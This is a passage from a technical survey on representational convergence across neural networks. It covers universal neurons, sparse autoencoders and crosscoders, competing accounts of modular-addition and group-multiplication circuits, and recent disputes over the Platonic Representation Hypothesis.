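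The universal neurons usually had a clear function. Some responded to one particular word, others to a comma in the previous position or to places in Canada. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responded to the letter and to tokens beginning with it. Universal neurons were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active. The activations of the other neurons were roughly normally distributed, as expected if each neuron added up many unrelated signals.

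Neurons without a close match could still play similar roles. In all five copies of the medium-sized model, neurons that raise the probability of a particular set of tokens became more common after about the middle of the network. Near the end, neurons that lower such probabilities became more common instead. The copies therefore had similar types of neurons at similar depths, even though few neurons had a counterpart by the stricter test.

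*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that disabling universal neurons, a small share of the total, significantly increases the model's prediction error. It also reports that these neurons appear early in training and that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages.

### Shared neurons across different designs

Models with different designs can have some neurons in common. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares eight vision models, including classifiers trained with and without labels, a version of CLIP, and three image generators. Two units count as a pair if each is among the other's five most strongly correlated units. After merging units that respond to the same thing, the paper typically found around 50 concepts shared by the models it compared. For pictures of people holding a fish called a tench, the shared concepts included the fish, the person's head and hands, and simpler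 properties such as contours and shading.

This is good evidence that models trained very differently can learn some of the same units. But the search was designed to find shared units, and a list of 50 concepts doesn't show how much of each model remains unmatched. The method also sets no minimum correlation, so two units can be each other's best match without matching well.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measured how the number of shared neurons changes with model size. Alexei Efros, the critic of the Platonic hypothesis, is one of the paper's authors. They compared pairs of models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia with OPT and OPT with Qwen2.5, and this time required each neuron to be the other's single best match. The largest models had about 30 billion parameters. For an average of x neurons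 per model, the number of shared neurons was approximately

R = c · x^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7.

If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the fraction of neurons that are shared falls by 60%. Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters showed a similar trend.

The search itself is unlikely to explain the match counts. Untrained networks had very few matches, with no consistent trend. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one trained model, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

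The falling share may not be evidence that larger models diverge. Most neurons don't seem to represent a single feature, which makes them a questionable unit of comparison.

### Why neurons may be the wrong unit

A layer with two neurons can represent three features that rarely occur together, an arrangement called superposition. For example, it could give fur the direction (1, 0), scales (−0.5, 0.87) and wheels (−0.5, −0.87). The second neuron then responds to both scales and wheels, with opposite signs. Another network could store the same features at different angles, so its neurons would mix them differently. With more features, there are more ways to mix them, and two networks are less likely to have matching neurons.

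Dravid and colleagues use superposition to explain why the share of matched neurons falls. In their theory, features have ranks r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the importance of a feature is proportional to r^(−β), with β > 1. Let s_r measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates feature r. A network with N neurons has a limited total amount of isolation to distribute, so it maximises

Σᵣ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN,

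where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a clean feature even cleaner brings little benefit. The solution follows in three steps.

1. At the optimum, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. This gives 1 + sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β for features up to a cutoff rank r₀, and sᵣ = 0 for the rest.
2. The sum of all the sᵣ then grows in proportion to r₀^β. Since it can't exceed κN, the cutoff r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β).
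3. Only well-isolated features produce neurons that match across networks, so the number of matches also grows in proportion to N^(1/β), more slowly than the number of neurons.

Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β values of about 2 to 1.4. The theory also predicts that shared neurons become more selective as models grow, while the others remain mixed. Dravid and colleagues found this pattern in both language and vision models, using approximate measures of selectivity. A single shared neuron in a Pythia model distinguished JavaScript from code in other languages almost perfectly.

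The theory assumes that all the networks have approximately the same features, ranked in the same order. The share of matched neurons could therefore fall even if the networks had exactly the same features. But the good fit doesn't confirm that assumption, because neurons would also fail to match if they represented features that the other network lacks. Deciding between these explanations requires a way to find features spread over several neurons.

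### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. As *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, it turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z and then reconstructs h from z. In its usual form, it computes

z = f(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d z + b_d.

Each entry of z is called a latent, and the corresponding column of W_d is its direction in the original activation space. The language model's weights stay fixed while the autoencoder learns W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d. The autoencoder is trained to keep ĥ close to h while using few latents at a time. To limit the number of active latents, some autoencoders use an L1 penalty on z, while TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. Ideally, fur, scales and wheels would each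 get their own latent, even though they share two neurons.

Latents can reconstruct a model's activations well without being the features the model uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them. For example, if every furry animal in the data also has whiskers, one latent for both fur and whiskers describes the activations as well as two separate latents would.

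### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the dictionary depends on the autoencoder's random seed. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the same activations from one layer of Pythia-160M, in the same order, and varied only the initial weights.

Paulo and Belrose matched the latents one-to-one by the cosine similarity of their directions, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents met this test, compared with 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. About 35% of the latents in any one of nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M had no counterpart in the other eight.

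All nine autoencoders were trained on the same language model, so these differences come from the autoencoders and can't be evidence that models diverge. But they greatly affect comparisons between models. By this test, two identical copies of Pythia-160M, each with its own autoencoder, would appear to differ in 58% of their features.

Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active. Its cosine similarity with the latent assigned to it in the other dictionary was only 0.10. On average, though, latents found by more autoencoders were easier to interpret. The most frequently active latents also tended to be shared, and the rarest to be unmatched.

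Agreement between the dictionaries depends on their design and training. Longer training increased the overlap, while increasing the dictionary size or the number of active latents reduced it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap using L1 autoencoders with smaller dictionaries. Some of the disagreement may come from different levels of detail. For example, one dictionary might have a latent for words starting with L, while another has separate latents for some of those words. One-to-one matching has the same weakness here as in the example of five and six units for faces.

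Researchers can also compare the overall arrangement of two dictionaries, as *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does. Similar feature spaces would be evidence of convergence, but weaker evidence than a match for every feature. A comparison that covers only latents with a good match also can't show what the unmatched ones represent.

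Any comparison of dictionaries from different models needs a baseline from comparing several dictionaries trained on the same model. Both comparisons have to use the same measure of similarity. Cosine similarity won't work across models, because their activation spaces have unrelated coordinates, but correlating the latents' activations on the same text would work in both cases. If 35% of latents matched between models and 42% matched between dictionaries of one model, most of the apparent divergence would come from the autoencoders.

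### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids matching two dictionaries by learning one for both models. It computes a single list of latents z for each input and gives every latent a direction a_i in model A and another direction b_i in model B:

ĥ_A = Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ, ĥ_B = Σᵢ zᵢbᵢ.

A latent is shared if its directions have similar lengths. If the length of b_i is almost zero, the latent helps reconstruct only A, and researchers may take it to be specific to A.

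*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that this inference can fail. The paper compares a language model with a version of it further trained for conversation. The two models were not trained independently, but the problems the paper identifies come from the crosscoder and could affect other pairs of models.

The first problem, called complete shrinkage, is a direct effect of the L1 penalty, which has the form λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖). Suppose that a feature contributes 1 to the activations of A and 0.15 to those of B. If the crosscoder reconstructs these contributions as p and q, it minimises

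(1 − p)² + (0.15 − q)² + λ(p + q).

With λ = 0.4, the best values are p = 0.8 and q = 0. Leaving out B's contribution increases the loss by less than the penalty for including it would. The feature then appears to exist only in A, even though B has a weaker version of it.

The second problem, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents a shared feature with two latents, one for each model. The L1 penalty does not prevent this. One latent with directions in both models adds zᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖) to the penalty, and two separate latents with the same activations add the same amount, zᵢ‖aᵢ‖ + zᵢ‖bᵢ‖. Among the latents that seemed specific to one of the two models, the paper reports pairs with identical directions.

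Most of the latents that the L1 crosscoder assigned only to the conversational model were not specific to it. A BatchTopK crosscoder did much better, and most of the latents it assigned only to that model passed the paper's tests for both problems. It limits how many latents can be active instead of penalising the size of their activations, so representing one feature twice uses up two of the allowed active latents.

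Crosscoders can also hide real differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that practically no latent in a standard crosscoder has a length of exactly zero in one model, because training rewards latents that help to reconstruct both. Researchers therefore have to select the latents with the most unequal lengths. The paper proposes reserving some latents for model A, some for model B and the rest for both. Each reserved latent's length in the other model is fixed at zero, which removes the training pressure for it to become shared.

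Reserving parts of a dictionary for each model makes model-specific features easier to find, but doesn't prove that the features found there are specific to one model. Training will tend to fill the reserved parts even if the two models have identical features, and the same feature could end up in both parts. A useful control would be to apply the method to two runs of one model that differ only in their seed and see what appears in the reserved parts.

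### What would establish a model-specific feature

If researchers find no counterpart in model B for a feature of model A in one search, the feature is only a candidate for a real difference between the models. To establish that A has the feature and B doesn't, they would need to rule out the following other explanations.

- The autoencoder or crosscoder may have produced it. The feature should recur in several dictionaries of A that were trained with different seeds and, ideally, with different sparsity methods.
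- B may represent it in another form. Researchers should try to predict the feature's activations from all the activations in each layer of B, and not only look for a matching neuron or latent. They also need to show that the same procedure succeeds on features that both models are known to have.
- There may be too few examples. A feature that is active on one token in a million would appear only about ten times in the 10 million tokens that Dravid and colleagues used.
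- The difference may come from the seed. If the claim is about a type of model instead of a single run, the feature should appear in several runs of A's recipe and in none of B's.

The model that predicts the feature from B's activations has to be simple, for the same reason a stitching layer does. Even if a simple predictor succeeds, B might contain the information without using it, and the two models would then differ in how they use it. Researchers could remove the feature from A and see which answers change. This would at least show what A uses the feature for, and they could then check whether B handles the same inputs in another way.

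Another test is to use inputs designed to activate the feature, such as the plain blue images that Nguyen and colleagues used. Two runs differed clearly in how strongly they responded to blue, although the less responsive run may still represent the colour with smaller activations. The unmatched units in the deeper layers of Li and colleagues' networks are weaker candidates for units without a counterpart, because the prediction method that failed on them did poorly on those layers as a whole.

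## Different algorithms for the same small task

When a neuron or dictionary feature in one network has no counterpart in another, it remains unclear whether the two networks compute their answers differently. In very small networks trained on arithmetic, researchers can reconstruct most of the computation from the weights and compare it directly, but they still disagree about how many algorithms the networks have learned.

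### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo n keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by n. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 5 = 3. Networks trained on this task often learn vectors that place the numbers on a circle. When n = 12, the number a sits at an angle of 30a°, at the point (cos 30a°, sin 30a°).

In the "clock" solution, which Neel Nanda and others had described earlier, the network adds the two angles by multiplying sines and cosines:

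cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

For 1 + 2, the angles are 30 and 60 degrees. The first line gives 0.87 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.87 = 0, and the second gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87 = 1 (using the unrounded values). The result is the point (0, 1), which is the position of 3. For 10 + 5, the angles add up to 450 degrees, which is the same direction as 90, so the result is again (0, 1). The network then scores each possible answer by how close its position is to this point.

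Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a second solution that needs no multiplication of the inputs.

1. Average the two numbers' vectors to get a point (m₁, m₂) inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre.
2. Find the line, whichever side of the centre the point is on. This requires absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute: u = |m₁| − |m₂| and v = (|m₁ + m₂| − |m₁ − m₂|)/√2.
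3. Score each possible answer by comparing its position with (u, v), which points approximately towards the correct one.

The lines divide the circle into slices, hence the name "pizza".

| Sum | Clock result | Average | Pizza result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 = 3 | (0, 1) | (0.68, 0.68) | (0, 0.97) |
| 10 + 5 = 3 | (0, 1) | (−0.18, −0.18) | (0, 0.26) |
| 0 + 6 = 6 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

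The pizza result gets weaker as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, and vanishes when they are exactly opposite. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for an answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c)),

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

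### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. They compared a standard transformer with one whose constant attention gave both numbers equal weight. In an algorithm called the pizza, the output scores depend only on the average of the two input vectors, so a small change to either vector has the same effect, whereas in one called the clock, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. The cosine similarity between the effects of changing each vector was 99% with constant attention and 33% with standard attention.

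A second test relied on only the pizza algorithm's scores depending on the difference a − b. Zhong and colleagues measured the spread of the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same difference, averaged it over the differences, and divided the result by the spread among all pairs. This ratio is low if the difference largely determines the score. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with standard attention. When they kept only one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

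They then trained many networks with attention between these two extremes. The networks tended to learn the pizza when attention was weaker and the clock when it was stronger, with a fairly sharp transition. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Some networks seemed to use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) also reports finding the pizza solution.

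These comparisons covered only networks whose number vectors formed nearly perfect circles. This group included 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In the other networks, the vectors formed shapes such as lines and more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail. The threshold for a circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have been close to circular, but the debate over clocks and pizzas still leaves out many networks that solved the task. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

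### Combining rearrangements

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. They call this a representation, but this report calls it a "matrix table" to avoid confusion with a network's activations. Each group has a limited number of basic matrix tables. The simplest useful one for S₅ assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others.

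In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks look up the matrices of both inputs, multiply them, and compare the product with the matrix of every possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm reduces to the clock. The paper examined networks of two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm.

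The matrix tables a network used varied by seed, as did the order in which it learned them. In 50 runs on S₅, the networks most often used two tables, typically the even-odd one and one with 4-by-4 matrices. Other runs used more tables or different ones, and none used the table with 6-by-6 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks draw on a common family of solutions, but against strong universality, in which similar training would always produce the same features and circuits.

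Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on S₅ and S₆ with the same architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), but reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort rearrangements into cosets. In the simplest case, a coset is the set of rearrangements that move a given object to the same position.

Suppose a neuron tests whether two rearrangements together move object 1 to position 5. The first moves the object to some intermediate position, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for positions 1 to 5. The second moves the content of some position to position 5, and the neuron receives that position's number with the opposite sign. If the first moves object 1 to position 2 and the second takes its object from position 2, the inputs 2 and −2 cancel. If the second takes its object from position 4 instead, the total is 4 and the neuron fires, which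 rules out position 5 for object 1. Another neuron with the signs reversed detects negative totals. Tests for all 25 combinations of object and position identify every rearrangement of five objects without multiplying matrices.

The evidence that the networks multiply matrices was therefore less specific than it seemed. Any function on a group can be written in terms of the group's matrix tables, just as a repeating signal can be written as a sum of waves. Finding a few tables in the weights shows that the network's functions can be written with only those tables, but not how the network combines the functions. Chughtai and colleagues showed that removing the component corresponding to the matrix product ruined performance, but a network could also produce that component by comparing cosets.

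Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both earlier accounts had missed. The matrices in a network's table permute a small set of vectors. For S₄, the rearrangements of four objects, one such set forms the corners of a tetrahedron, and each matrix rotates or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners change places. One can describe this as a matrix acting on space or as a list of which corner goes where. The networks have a neuron for each pair of vectors b and b′ in the set, and in a suitable arrangement its activation is

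ReLU[a · (b − b′)],

where a is a fixed vector and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron is silent when b and b′ coincide, like the coset neuron whose inputs cancel.

To test their account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. It ran three times faster than an exhaustive test and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their S₅ networks. They could not obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55%, the weaker guarantee may mean that the networks work differently or that the account is too imprecise. The results are still much better evidence than a plausible reading of the weights, and they suggest that the two earlier teams had mostly given incomplete descriptions of the same mechanism.

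### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and coset circuits all use one strategy, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, several remainders can together identify a number, though each alone only narrows the possibilities. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

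A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, but a network can do something similar by combining several circles. Each circle gives high scores to a range of answers, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them. In Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network, consecutive numbers were 3/59, 17/59 and 44/59 of a full turn apart on three circles. Adding the clock scores from these circles gives the correct answer a total of 3 and every wrong answer at most about 1.9.

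McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers under many training settings. Most first-layer neurons closely followed a single wave, and the number of different frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n. But one-layer networks without learned number vectors used all the available frequencies, about n/2, so the logarithmic growth isn't universal. The definition of a coset is also very broad, since the researchers acknowledge that any neuron with a wave-like response satisfies their theorem about cosets. Knowing that two networks fit the abstract algorithm therefore reveals little about how each computes its answer, and the researchers accept that clock and pizza circuits can be very different implementations.

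A later paper from much of the same team makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock doesn't occur in practice. They start from first-layer neurons whose input has the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron. If φ = ψ, the neurons on one circle receive only the sum of the two numbers' vectors, as in the pizza solution, and their inputs form a disc. If φ and ψ are independent, the neurons retain both numbers' positions separately, in the shape of a torus. Neither case produces the clock's sum of angles.

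They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one said to use the clock algorithm and the other the pizza, and found the same disc in both. They also trained networks without attention that receive the two number vectors side by side. These networks formed a torus and scored like clocks on both of Zhong and colleagues' tests, even though they lack the attention needed to multiply the inputs as the clock does. The tests therefore can't establish that a network uses the clock.

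Standard and constant attention still gave clearly different results in the similarity test. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some neurons in the standard-attention networks contained a component that depends on the sum a + b, as the clock would require. Their evidence makes a pure clock unlikely in these networks, but doesn't show that the two kinds of attention lead to identical computations.

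### Facts or levels of description?

The two sides disagree about whether the first layer computes a sum of angles, which is a factual question about particular weights that further measurements can answer. But they can accept all the measurements and still disagree about whether disc and torus networks use the same algorithm.

| Level of description | What differs | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
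| Overall strategy | whether the network combines several partial tests of the answer | largely shared among the networks analysed |
| Operation on each circle | multiplying or averaging | disputed for standard attention |
| First-layer geometry | disc or torus | depends on how the inputs are combined |
| Choice of circles or matrix tables | which ones, and how many | varies by seed |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc and the torus as one class because the disc is a projection of the torus, but the projection discards information. On the 12-number circle, the pairs 0 + 6 and 1 + 7 have different sums but both fall at the centre of the disc, whereas the torus keeps them apart. A network with only one such circle would fail on these pairs if it used the disc, but could answer them if it used the torus. The lower-level description, which distinguishes the disc from the torus, is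 therefore more useful for predicting what happens when someone removes a circle.

The choice of circles can also have the opposite effect and make networks with the same algorithm look different. If consecutive numbers are one fifty-ninth of a turn apart on the circle, the neighbours of 0 are 1 and 58. If they are 17 fifty-ninths apart, the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52. If one network used the first circle and another used the second, their mutual kNN could be low even though they compute their answers in the same way, because the order of the numbers around the circle changes their nearest neighbours without changing the algorithm.

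### From toy tasks to large models

These networks show that perfect accuracy and identical training data don't guarantee identical internals, as expected from the theory of non-unique solutions. They can't show how often large models diverge. Modular addition with a prime n is unusually symmetric, because reordering the numbers turns any frequency into any other. No frequency is inherently better, so different runs ending up with different ones is not surprising. Real-world concepts, such as dogs and jellyfish, aren't interchangeable in this way. The variation on S₅ is stronger evidence, because its matrix tables differ in size and usefulness, and training still didn't settle on one set.

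The toy networks also learn only one task, so they can't be used to test Huh and colleagues' argument that fewer solutions are possible when a network must learn many tasks. Chughtai and colleagues did not test whether their findings apply to larger models performing practical tasks, and the other studies of modular addition report similar limits.

Identifying the algorithm a network uses is probably difficult in large models too. Chughtai and colleagues' main network had 128 hidden neurons and a task with a complete mathematical description, yet two teams attributed different algorithms to networks of this kind. A claim that two large models use the same algorithm, or different ones, should therefore specify the level of description and include a test that the rival account would fail.

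## Image and text models: does agreement grow with capability?

Nobody can yet reconstruct the algorithms of large models as fully as those of networks that do modular addition, so the debate about image and text models relies on comparing the geometry of their representations. It began in 2024, when Huh and colleagues reported that the better a language model predicted text, the more its representations agreed with those of image models. Five research teams re-examined that trend in 2026 and reached different conclusions about what it shows.

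### The original test

An image model and a plain language model can't process the same inputs, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. The image model gives a table of similarities among the images, and the language model gives one for the captions. Since each caption belongs to one image, the two tables can be compared entry by entry.

Huh and colleagues compared image and text models using mutual kNN with k = 10. Their highest score was 0.16, which means that an image's ten nearest neighbours and its caption's ten nearest neighbours had 1.6 items in common on average. By chance, they would have about 0.1 items in common.

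"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured a language model's capability by how few bits it needed to encode each byte of web text, since better predictions allow shorter encodings. Agreement with image models rose roughly linearly as language models improved on this measure, and better image models also agreed more with language models. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, an image model trained without text, did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. CLIP's image networks, which learned from captions, agreed with language models more than the other image models did, and some of that agreement disappeared after fine-tuning on ImageNet labels. One would expect training on captions to increase agreement with language models, so this result is a useful check on the measure of agreement.

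However, the larger models in these families also tend to be deeper and wider, which can inflate similarity scores.

### Shared neighbours without shared distances

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 12 language models from three families (BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and 17 image models from five, which makes 204 pairs. For each measure, they correlated the scores with the language models' capability, before and after permutation calibration. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. For mutual kNN, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

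After calibration, RBF CKA with a narrow bandwidth, which depends mainly on nearby inputs, showed no agreement between the models. Their representations matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships. They present this weaker claim as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. They report little evidence of global convergence but do not claim to have disproved it. After calibration, the correlation between capability and linear CKA was still 0.45, so capability accounted for about 20% of the variance, down from about 74% before calibration.

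Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration itself can remove a real trend. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the highest score among all pairs of layers. The chance level of CKA differs between layers because it grows with the number of dimensions that a layer effectively uses. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold for the highest score follows the largest chance level of any pair, even though the highest real score may come from a different pair.

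Suppose a small language model has a best CKA of 0.30 with some image model, and a larger language model has 0.40. If their thresholds are 0.10 and 0.30, their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.14, so calibration reverses the upward trend. A single layer with many effective dimensions in the larger model could cause this.

Shi and colleagues tested the explanation on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA, averaged over the image models.

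| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew about four times as fast as the threshold. In the other three families, the largest chance level grew at least as fast as the score. When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers at a fixed depth, in the middle or at the end of the models, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

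This seems right, but their results are not strong evidence that global convergence occurs. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair separately before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, which Shi and colleagues had predicted would not happen. The two protocols also test different things. Calibrating the maximum is appropriate for testing whether the best match found in a search exceeds what the search would find by chance, but it is a poor way to find out whether corresponding layers become more alike as models grow.

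More worryingly, even the trend that remained after calibration can depend, at a fixed layer, on how researchers treat a few extreme values. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations and rescale each vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues rescaled the vectors without clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual kNN.

### From a thousand images to fifteen million

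In a collection of only 1,024 images, a photograph's nearest neighbour may have little to do with it, because the collection contains nothing closer. Two models can then agree on the neighbour for lack of alternatives. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still agree when the neighbours come from a larger collection, or gallery. Alexei Efros, the critic of the Platonic hypothesis, co-wrote the paper.

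The original 1,024 pairs remained the queries, but their neighbours now came from a gallery of one million Wikipedia images with captions, and then from one of 15 million pairs from the web. The neighbours did become closer. With the gallery of one million, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 in the language model OpenLLaMA.

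Agreement between the two models, measured by mutual kNN, fell from 0.135 in the original gallery to 0.008 in the gallery of 15 million with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. At 0.008, a query's ten image neighbours and ten caption neighbours share an item in fewer than one case in twelve. That is still far above chance, which would give about one case in 150,000. But most of the matches that Koepke and colleagues inspected in the large galleries were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same photograph cropped slightly differently.

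A photograph of a car illustrates the problem. In a small gallery, both models may pick the only other car. In a large one, they make different but reasonable choices. The image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make.

Scores fell much less for pairs of models that handle the same kind of data. In the large galleries, these pairs scored between 0.35 and 0.62. But some of them are very similar models, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, so their scores are a demanding standard for pairs of an image model and a text model.

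The score also remained stable when k grew with the gallery. If k is always 1% of the gallery, it is about 10 for 1,024 items and 150,000 for 15 million. Image and text models therefore agree about as much in large galleries as in small ones on which 1% of items are most similar to a given item, but in large galleries they hardly agree on the closest few. The trend with capability also depends on k. In the gallery of one million, stronger language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 at k = 10, but they did at k = 10,000.

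This affects the Aristotelian hypothesis too. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the gallery, so the neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues call local are fairly broad. Koepke and colleagues suggest that the local agreement, which survived calibration, and the global agreement, which didn't, both reflect the same coarse overlap.

Shi and colleagues answer that the collapse is at least partly an effect of the collection's size. In a larger collection, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so a small disagreement about distances can push some of them out of the top ten. They measured this on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, all from one dataset, so the source did not change as it did in the experiment with 15 million. As the sets grew, the median score of image-text pairs at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

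| Pairs of models | Effect of doubling the collection on mutual kNN (k = 10) |
|---|---|
| Pythia models that differ only in their seed | falls by less than 1% |
| Two image models | falls by about 14% |
| Image model and language model | falls by about 33% |
| Unrelated representations | falls by 50% |

These figures, which follow from the slopes that Shi and colleagues report, support Koepke and colleagues more than the phrase "scale effect" suggests. A finer scale is a harder test, but models that represent the inputs alike can pass it, as the Pythia pairs did. Image and text models do much worse as the scale gets finer. Koepke and colleagues also say that a fixed k tests finer distinctions in a larger gallery, so the two teams largely agree about the mechanism. On the corrected reading, agreement between image and text models was always low at fine scales, which the small gallery could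 not show, and it does not decline as more data become available.

Agreement between image models that differ in training also falls as the collection grows, so there is some fine-scale disagreement even between models that have seen only images.

Koepke and colleagues also criticise the original test for assuming that each image has exactly one caption. They used one dataset with 11 generated captions for each image and another with 12 generated images for each caption. The extra items lowered mutual kNN, even when k was 1% of the gallery and any caption of the right image counted as a match. The nearest neighbour of an image may now be another picture of the same scene, while the nearest neighbour of its caption still describes a different scene. They rightly treat this as a fault of the measure, because the score falls without any change in the models.

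### Do newer language models continue the trend?

The language models in the original test date from 2024 or earlier. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, stronger successors should agree more with image models. Koepke and colleagues ran the original test on 55 language models and fitted a line to the older ones. They then checked how well it predicted the agreement of newer models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the original set, on at least one benchmark. Their measure was

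R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is a new model's agreement with DINOv2, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the new models. A perfect prediction gives 1, and guessing the average for every model gives 0.

On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, so the line predicted less accurately than simply using the average. Agreement had levelled off while benchmark scores kept rising. Leaving out models with additional training for instructions or reasoning did not change this. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction (R² of 0.30 and 0.49). However, recent models score so highly on these measures that they are hard to tell apart.

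A negative R² means that the old line does not fit the new models, not that agreement has stopped growing. If the new models all have similar agreement, Σ(y − ȳ)² is small, and even a modest overestimate makes R² strongly negative. The image model could also be limiting agreement. Koepke and colleagues saw the same levelling off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they did not test newer image and language models growing together.

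In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) identify the captions as the cause. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer image model, and measured how closely mutual kNN correlated with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short generated captions (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia captions (WIT) | 0.46 |
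| Long captions written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The same captions cut to 10% of their length | 0.59 |

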